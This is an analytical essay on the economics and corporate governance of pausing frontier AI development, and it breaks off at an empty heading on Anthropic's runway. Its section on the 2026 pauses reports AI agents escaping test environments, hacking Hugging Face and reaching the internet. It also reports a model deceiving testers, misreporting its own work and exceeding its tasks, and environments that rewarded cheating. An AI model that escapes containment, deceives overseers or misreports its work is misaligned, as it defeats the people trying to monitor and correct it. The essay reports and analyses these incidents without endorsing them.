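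Suppose a search business earns a profit of 100 a year. Its owner could build an AI product that would earn 60 but reduce search profit by 40, because people would search less. If nobody else can build the product, the owner earns 120 with it and 100 without it, so stopping would cost the owner 20. A newcomer with no search business would lose the whole 60.

Google's early history with chatbots looks a little like this. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA. It opened a chatbot to the public only in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google may have waited partly to protect search, but that wasn't the only reason. CNBC reported in December 2022 that its executives had told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

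### What changes when rivals build it anyway

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). They pointed out that if the monopolist doesn't invent the new product, a newcomer may, which would shrink the old profit anyway. The monopolist should therefore compare having the invention with facing a rival who has it.

They imagined the two companies bidding for a patent that only one can own. Let M be the monopolist's total profit if it wins. If the newcomer wins, let D be the monopolist's profit and N the newcomer's.

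```
newcomer's highest bid:       N
monopolist's highest bid:     M − D
monopolist bids more if:      M > N + D
```

Two competitors usually earn less between them (N + D) than one company that controls both products (M), because competition pushes prices down. The monopolist therefore usually outbids the newcomer. In the search example, M is 120 and D and N are 60 each, so the bids are equal. Any price competition would make the monopolist's bid higher.

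The table applies this to a company deciding whether to stop. It assumes the AI product earns its owner 60 even if rivals sell something similar.

| Yearly profit | If it builds | If it stops | Given up by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company, nobody else builds | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Search company, rivals build anyway | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Newcomer | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the middle row, search loses 40 whether or not its owner pauses, so pausing no longer protects any search income. The owner gives up as much by pausing as the newcomer does. It can bear that loss more easily, because it still earns 60 from search while the newcomer earns nothing, but it has no more reason than the newcomer to pause.

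Frontier AI has nothing quite like the patent in Gilbert and Newbery's model. Google can't keep OpenAI out of the market by training a better Gemini, so it has less reason to race than their monopolist does. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) also weakens their result. In her model, nobody knows who will finish first, and an incumbent may invest less than a challenger if the invention is big enough to take over the market, because working faster ends the incumbent's existing profits sooner. Some of Arrow's effect can therefore remain in a race.

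The effect also depends on how much the new product displaces. If AI took nothing from search, the owner would give up 60 by stopping even if nobody else built the product. Google's search revenue was still growing in late 2026, and chatbots threaten Meta's advertising even less. The hypothetical loss of 40 out of 100 therefore probably overstates how much either company would protect by stopping.

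### A joint pause

If everyone stops, the search company gives up 20 and the newcomer 60. But the search company could gain from a joint pause if competition among AI developers would cut each one's AI profit from 60 to 30. It would then earn 90 in the race, 60 from search and 30 from AI, but keep its 100 in the pause. The newcomer would still lose, since it would earn 30 in the race and nothing in the pause.

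Only the profits that the next models would create or displace belong in this comparison, because developers keep selling their existing models during a pause.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by carrying on whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. Both companies in the example do better by carrying on, but the newcomer would prefer a joint pause only if it cares about something besides profit. With an AI profit of 60, the newcomer would have to value the reduction in danger from a joint pause at 60, whereas 20 would be enough for the search company. To stop alone, each would have to value the reduction at 60, and a unilateral pause would probably reduce the danger less than a joint one.

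So a diversified company should be easier to bring into a joint pause than a standalone lab, as long as its competitors pause too. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the AI frontier to China if only American developers slow down. If Chinese developers kept training, the search company would again be in the situation shown in the middle row of the table.

### Dependence on investors

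A standalone lab also has reason not to stop alone because rivals could exploit its need for money. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained how in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990). Investors can't easily tell whether a company's poor results come from bad luck or from managers wasting or hiding money, so they protect themselves by refusing further funding after poor results. A rival with plenty of cash can cut its prices to worsen the company's results and wait for the investors to leave.

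Suppose a price cut costs a rival $10bn and the rival would gain $40bn if the lab's investors withdrew. The price cut pays if it raises the chance of withdrawal by more than 25 percentage points. That would be hard to achieve against a lab that was doubling its sales, but easier against a paused lab with flat sales and already nervous investors.

Investors could remove the rival's motive by promising funding regardless of results, but they would then lose their control over the managers. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, investors have to balance deterring the rival against disciplining the managers. A lab can also raise the money in advance, as Anthropic did. It had about $132bn in reserves at the end of September 2026, before its listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

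Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, two months before a smaller cut by Anthropic. This is poor evidence of predatory pricing, because models also become cheaper to run and OpenAI itself depends on investors. Alphabet and Meta are closer to the rich rival in the theory, but Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and would lose money on that stake if it drove Anthropic's investors away.

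A parent company protects its lab from outside investors but exposes it to trouble elsewhere in the group. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) examines what happened after the price of oil fell by about half in 1986. American oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses, compared with other firms in the same industries, even though cheaper oil had not made those businesses' own projects any worse. The cuts fell mainly on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

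Most AI labs inside large companies presumably receive that kind of subsidy. A collapse in advertising revenue could therefore slow frontier training at Meta or Google for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company might speed it up again as soon as advertising recovered. So far money has moved towards AI. According to Asianet Newsable, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 investment plan from $130bn to $135bn despite its large legal charge. It also expected smaller losses at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, as it shifted money from there to AI.

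### Do companies take fewer precautions when money is short?

Research on other industries suggests that a company that can afford to halt would choose to. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits later had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially the smaller airlines. Rose compared accidents with earlier profits, so the cost of a crash could not explain the weak finances. An airline short of cash might put off maintenance or train its pilots less, although the study did not measure either.

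*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, matched American government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, and they rose after a company's cash flow fell and declined after it improved.

Companies with more debt may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied companies that gained cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law briefly let American companies bring home foreign profits at a low tax rate. Injury rates fell at companies that gained cash this way, which makes it more likely that the extra cash itself reduced injuries. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so spending less on safety seems to have hurt shareholders too.

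AI developers face a similar temptation. Testing and security cost money now, and any benefit comes later. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic describes its safety work in its prospectus as resource-intensive, with an unclear financial return. A lab running out of money might test its models less thoroughly or release them sooner.

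A rich developer still might not pause. The profitable airlines in Rose's study had fewer accidents, but they kept flying. Pausing frontier development is more like grounding part of the fleet, and neither study measured whether richer companies were more willing to do that. A developer with plenty of cash could spend it on safety research, more chips for the next model, or both.

The reasons for weak finances differ as well. An airline can run short of cash because fares drop, whereas OpenAI is short of cash largely because it has chosen to build so much, and more money might lead it to build more. Airlines and factories also have accidents often enough for managers, insurers and regulators to learn from them. A frontier model might cause no serious harm for years and then a great deal at once, mostly to people who had never dealt with the developer. For these reasons, the studies are better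 evidence that a struggling lab would cut corners on safety than that a wealthy one would be careful.

### Who can order a halt?

At each of these companies, the chief executive can order a halt as part of running the business. It is harder to say who could force a halt on an unwilling chief executive, or end one the chief executive had ordered.

| Company | Who can overrule the chief executive? | Could outside shareholders do it alone? |
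|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board on which a trust elects four of seven directors | No |
| OpenAI | A board appointed by the OpenAI Foundation | No |
| Meta | In practice nobody, while Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | No |
| Alphabet | The board, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin if they vote together | No |
| Microsoft | The board | Yes, by electing new directors |

Zuckerberg has the most personal power. His special shares carry ten votes each and give him about 61% of the votes, although he owns about an eighth of the company. He could stop Meta's frontier training and keep his job, but nobody could make him stop. A lawsuit has challenged Meta's plan to preserve his control while it issues new shares, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

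Founder control doesn't make a company cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to settle the matter. With ordinary voting rights, those shareholders might have forced a change earlier, but they might equally have opposed a pause in frontier AI development that lowered their share price.

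Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could pause frontier training if they accepted the decision or stayed out of it. Microsoft's shares all carry one vote each, and large fund managers hold many of them on behalf of savers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, would have to persuade a board that shareholders elect every year.

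Directors of an ordinary American company could still defend a pause in court. Judges give them a lot of freedom to decide what is best for the company in the long run, and avoiding a disaster would be a plausible reason to pause. The next shareholder vote is probably a bigger obstacle than the law.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's directors can therefore justify a costly pause more easily than Microsoft's can, though the law doesn't require them to order one.

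Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that elects most of the board. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can't order a halt. It would have to persuade or replace the directors it had elected, and the board could then instruct or dismiss Dario Amodei. This might take weeks, which could be too slow if a dangerous training run was already under way.

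Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven can direct it. If they can't agree, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's, so outside investors would in effect decide.

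The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500 found no such share in Anthropic's first confidential draft, which left control with the trust alone. thezvi reads the final prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees vote on a few such matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

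Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that helps choose directors. If management did not want to halt, it would therefore have some influence over who joined the board that was supposed to check it.

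Anthropic's founders also own a lot of ordinary shares. Dario Amodei's 245 million were worth about $20.4bn at the offering price. If a pause reduced that price by three-eighths, as in the earlier example of a lab that loses a year's growth, his holding would lose $7.6bn. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so he would bear only about $1.5bn of that loss himself. But a founder who cares about the charities may mind their loss as much as his own.

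Outside shareholders can't stop Anthropic from pausing, and the company says its structure may lead to decisions that harm their financial interests. They can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Anthropic has enough cash to ignore them for a while, but perhaps not through a long pause.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, is not a director of the company. Most of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation was largely overseeing its own directors.

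OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to use its power over the chief executive in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The dismissal also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, so many staff had a financial interest in his return as well as loyalty to him. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

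That dispute was not about pausing a model, and the directors explained their decision badly. It still suggests that a board with the legal right to stop a lab can fail because the staff can leave to work elsewhere. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it ordered a long pause that the founders and researchers opposed. A pause that the researchers wanted would be much easier to carry out.

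### Can a lab inside a parent stop on its own?

A lab owned by a larger company could probably halt only for as long as its parent agreed. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and can presumably delay a training run or a release, but he reports to Pichai. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. DeepMind has no separate board like Anthropic's that can overrule its owner.

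A parent company must also consider its own customers. If Google's cloud division had promised clients a new Gemini model, Pichai would have to weigh DeepMind's concerns against those contracts. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own AI development, would face similar pressure. Elon Musk, however, controls xAI's parent, SpaceX, and could order xAI to stop without asking anyone.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish who can halt training or deployment, what would trigger a halt, and whether the halt would hold if competitors continued. They would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number that outsiders could check, and a stop that someone had used or tested. They compare this with Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production without being punished. A lab inside a large company would have to say whether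 the parent company's chief executive could overrule the person who ordered the halt.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to have the clearest promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

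Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. For these models, Anthropic promises security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and published reports on risk. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will try to meet that standard if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it "cannot commit" to meeting it alone.

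In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

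This argument would apply even if Anthropic had unlimited money. It also suits Anthropic commercially, because the company sells the models it would have to stop improving. The argument is more convincing for longer pauses. A lab that stopped for a month would still have good models to study, but after three years it might have little to teach the leading labs. The argument also depends on rivals not slowing down in response, and some might find it easier to slow down once another lab had.

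Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions of the policy mentioned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The essay accepts that Anthropic had let people think the promise was binding.

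In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust could therefore obtain independent evidence that a pause was needed, but neither change obliges Anthropic to act on it.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

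In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He offered to have Anthropic take one step alone by giving outside evaluators the same access to its models as employees. He also asked for American regulation and, until that was in place, voluntary cooperation between labs under a legal waiver from the government (Hindustan Times, *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*).

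Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared. The company said its call for a slower pace was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research, not the ones it was selling. The distinction is reasonable, but it also lets Anthropic put off any sacrifice. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. On that reading, Anthropic wants the industry to slow down on the models its own business needs most.

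Amodei went further on the day Anthropic listed. He promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, Hindustan Times reports, and he attached no condition about competitors. Anthropic's written policy allows such a pause but doesn't require one, so investors and the public have only his promise that it would happen.

Altman said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. This is a small concession, since evaluators' findings don't delay a release unless somebody acts on them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

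Zuckerberg was less convinced, and implied in mid-September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). One possible explanation, based on Arrow's argument, is that AI displaces very little of Meta's advertising income, so Meta has no large existing profit for a joint pause to protect. Hassabis, whose parent company has a search business to protect, was more sympathetic to Amodei. But two executives are a very small sample, and both may simply have been saying what they thought about the danger.

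### What the diversified companies have published

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In the first version, from May 2024, Google said it would pause further development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model approached such a level before the protections were ready. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google could afford a pause far more easily than Anthropic, but it reserved this freedom a year before Anthropic did.

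Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) contains a firmer promise, which is to pause development and deployment of a model if Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce its risks. Keeping that promise would cost Microsoft less than it would cost Google, because Microsoft can keep selling OpenAI's models. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But the promise applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched what a rival already offered might not count.

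Developers that will pause only if their rivals do must be able to check whether those rivals have stopped. Evaluators with the same access as employees could tell them whether a rival had a large training run under way, if the evaluators' agreements allowed them to share that information. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, which would let each check on the other, but a joint pause would also need something similar at Google, Meta and xAI.

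## What did the pauses of 2026 cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their frontier training in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time. The clearest loss came from a delay to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which probably cost the company less than $1bn in sales. Anthropic's longest delay is unlikely to affect its sales before 2027, and the other pauses were too short and limited to noticeably affect either company's accounts.

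| Case | What stopped | How long | Why | What continued | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Smaller runs, customer products | Astra some weeks late |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got online | Sales and new releases | None clear |
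| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Cancelled | Poor results in safety tests | Other GPT-6 models | One lost release |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Models got into real systems during tests | Sales and a new release | None clear |
| Anthropic, new base model | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Sales of existing models | A later model in 2027 |

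### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI found out about a week later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release.

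Reinforcement learning was the obvious thing to stop because it lets a capable model run code and use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes frontier reinforcement learning runs as among the company's riskiest work because they can give an advanced model access to sensitive systems and networks.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, up to 39 days after the July shutdown. Meanwhile, it continued smaller runs and work on customer products, and it moved safety research to the newly secured systems first. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It then stopped any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI told the American government that it would delay the release, according to a White House official quoted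 in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Astra's release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly by the pause and partly by extra safety work afterwards. Astra came out on 3 September.

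A rough estimate of OpenAI's lost sales is $0.9bn. The company took in $10bn in the third quarter. Its run rate of about $50bn in September implies sales of $4.2bn that month and an average of $2.9bn in July and August. The estimate assumes that GPT-6 caused the whole increase of $1.3bn a month and would have launched three weeks earlier without the pause. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI's sales were already growing, but it could be higher if the pause also delayed the models that came after Astra.

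OpenAI's new monitoring will add to the cost of every training run it covers, even if the company never pauses again. Automated detectors watch a model while it works and pass suspicious activity to more thorough systems, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, which is the computing a model uses to produce answers or attempt tasks. A training run that used $100m of inference computing would need about another $20m for monitoring.

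### The September stop

OpenAI's stricter controls failed to prevent a second incident. On 20 September, a research model in training bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it offline and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

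During its pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The Tribune reports that the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. Some of the lost time therefore went into improving security, which may have spared the company a longer pause later.

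Customers could easily have missed the episode, because a halt in training does not delay a model that is already finished. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident.

Together, the two stops took up about 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. They did not cover exactly the same models, and OpenAI says the first "did not halt all research". Still, a lab that lost a third of its reinforcement learning time every quarter would probably soon fall behind its rivals.

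### The cancelled release

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its assigned task. In some tests it gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

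Cancelling so late saved OpenAI very little money. Its lost sales depend on whether customers would have wanted the model. OpenAI had designed it to do long tasks with little supervision, but a business can't leave an agent alone if it misreports its own work. This safety problem also made the model less useful to customers, so OpenAI may have given up less than the word "shelved" suggests.

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI went on selling GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and that a spokesperson promised more models soon. The mixed reception of GPT-6.2 seems to have been a large part of the reason for OpenAI's disappointing sales later that autumn, and nobody knows whether the unreleased GPT-6.1 would have sold better.

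### Anthropic's slowdowns

Anthropic first slowed product development to work on security in April, months before it reported any break-ins. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. At an assumed $1m a year each, 150 engineers cost about $38m for three months, though the features they didn't build may have been worth more.

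In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts. Some environments rewarded cheating or included tasks that the model could not complete honestly, and Anthropic was building new ones faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using. The freeze delayed any improvement that depended on new tasks, though it was not quite a pause, because freezing changes to the tasks is different from stopping training.

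A more substantial halt followed in August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, but had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. The essay *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that the training pause was plausibly much more expensive than the testing pause.

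The August pause had no obvious effect on what Anthropic sold. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 around the time it disclosed the pause. The same essay suggests that the model had finished training some time earlier and needed only final checks. If so, the pause could have delayed only later models.

### A late start for Anthropic's next model

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in October that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes this as a pause in training, but pre-training had apparently not yet begun.

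On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety work from the teams that train and run frontier models. Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

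It is unclear whether the prospectus and Amodei were describing the same delay. If they were, it lasts at least six weeks. If Anthropic had already moved the start to November and then moved it again, the two delays add up to more than ten weeks.

If the new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by $1.8bn a month, as much as the company's growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $2.5bn in sales. At the company's usual cost of serving customers, that is about $2.1bn in margin, or 0.14% of its $1.5tn valuation at listing. Anthropic could recover part of the loss by using the idle training chips to serve customers. The loss would be far larger if customers left for a rival during those six weeks and never came back.

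Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The company also says safety measures may slow its progress, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). These warnings are more credible than most in a prospectus because Anthropic had already delayed a training run.

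### Delays at Meta and Google

In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The delay can't have cost Meta much in direct sales, because its income outside advertising was at most $0.5bn a month.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model*. Developers drop models for reasons other than safety, such as delays or disappointing results. Google's decision shouldn't be counted as a pause without evidence that safety was a reason.

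### Sales and share prices afterwards

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the quarter of its first pause, while Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when it stopped its higher-risk training. Neither change should be attributed to the pauses. OpenAI had cut its prices in July and launched GPT-6 in September. Anthropic also cut prices, and it was competing with GPT-6. Even a $0.9bn loss from a pause would be hard to detect in OpenAI's $3.3bn rise in quarterly revenue.

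Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while its product teams had stopped work on most new features. The timing is misleading because customers were rapidly taking up products that Anthropic had already released. Without the interruption, they might have bought still more.

Pauses also take time to affect sales, because a base model that starts pre-training in January must go through reinforcement learning and testing before anyone can buy it. Anthropic's accounts for late 2026 could therefore look excellent even if the pause turned out to be very expensive.

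Share prices react sooner, but they are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly half between 24 November and early December, and Amodei announced the six-week delay during that period. Investors may have been rewarding the delay, but there are other possible explanations for the rise. The shares had fallen sharply in their first few days of trading, before the announcement, and investors had known since October that Anthropic had delayed a training run. OpenAI's disappointing autumn sales may also have made Anthropic more attractive to investors.

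By contrast, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking after two training stops and a cancelled release, but investors had several other reasons to hesitate.

A pause would have to last much longer before its effect stood out. Each lab had finished models ready to release while part of its training was stopped, so customers kept getting new ones. The 2026 pauses are reasonable evidence that a lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks without an obvious loss of customers, but they don't show what would happen in a pause of six months or a year.

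### Why did the labs with most to lose stop?

The clearest halts in training came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose income depends most on new models. This is evidence against the idea that richer companies are more willing to pause. The two labs also had other reasons to stop, so their halts don't show that dependence on models makes a company cautious.

OpenAI's two training stops and Anthropic's August pause all came after their models had gained access they should not have had. A fair test of how money affects the decision to pause would need a similar break-in at a diversified company, to see whether that company also stopped. Without such a case, we can't tell whether the standalone labs were more willing to pause or had more need to.

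OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests rather than a particular break-in, and Amodei said no specific incident had caused Anthropic's six-week delay. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That delay is the best evidence of voluntary restraint, although it came after a summer of incidents. Amodei still called a general halt in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

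Money may have made Anthropic's restraint easier. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's record listing, when it could comfortably pay its bills while delaying a training run. OpenAI's finances were tighter, and its complete stops were shorter. With only two labs to compare, this is weak evidence that cash makes a standalone lab more patient.

Disclosure is another possible explanation. A six-week delay to a new model matters to anyone buying Anthropic's shares, so the company had good reason to disclose it in its prospectus. A similar delay might make little difference to Alphabet's or Microsoft's total income, so neither would have the same reason to tell investors. The comparison leaves out any company that stopped a training run without telling anyone, so it can't show that Google, Microsoft or xAI never did.

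Even Anthropic was slow to disclose its pauses, describing the April freeze only at the end of August. In mid-August it was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then it had probably already stopped its higher-risk training, or was only just resuming it. A developer's public statements are therefore a poor guide to what it is doing with its training runs.

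Both labs were also under unusual scrutiny. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that they were preparing to list their shares and that outside groups were reviewing the incidents. Investors were worried too. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether the labs could keep growing. A short pause that reassured customers and investors might have been good business.

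Pressure from staff is less likely to explain the difference. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development. Some people in the industry attributed the labs' pauses to the letter. But employees of two diversified companies also signed, so the letter can't easily explain why the known training halts were at OpenAI and Anthropic, unless support was much stronger there.

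Standalone labs may also have gained more from pausing. Anthropic's models are almost its entire business, and a thief who copied their weights could undercut it or sell them to a rival. Alphabet would still have its search engine after such a theft. Anthropic's dependence on its models makes a pause expensive, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to pause when the danger is theft. That reason is much weaker when the danger falls mainly on people outside the company.

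Both labs kept competing. Reuters reported that within days of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Anthropic was weighing a new release to answer GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day training stop and in the same week that OpenAI released Sol and Luna. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions by individual companies.

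## How many months would each company's money last?

If a pause cut their revenue in half, Anthropic could pay its bills for about 33 months and OpenAI for between 13 and 16. Alphabet and Meta could avoid running out of money by building fewer data centres, and Microsoft could keep building at its present rate. The estimate for OpenAI is the least certain because the company has not published when its bills are due.

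### The calculation

```
monthly shortfall = running costs + compute payments due
                  + unavoidable investment − revenue kept
runway in months  = liquid funds ÷ monthly shortfall
```

The count starts on 1 October 2026 because the latest accounts run to the end of September. In the three cases, revenue from AI models stays steady, falls by half or falls by 80%. Any fall happens on the first day and lasts. Neither lab lost revenue during its weak spells in 2026, so the 80% case is meant as an extreme.

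The estimates leave out new borrowing, share sales after November 2026, layoffs and renegotiated contracts. A company in trouble would try all of these, so the runway is how long it could wait before needing them, not a forecast of when it would go bankrupt. The estimates treat all lost revenue as lost cash, because a lab that rents its chips on fixed terms saves almost nothing by serving fewer customers.

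### Anthropic

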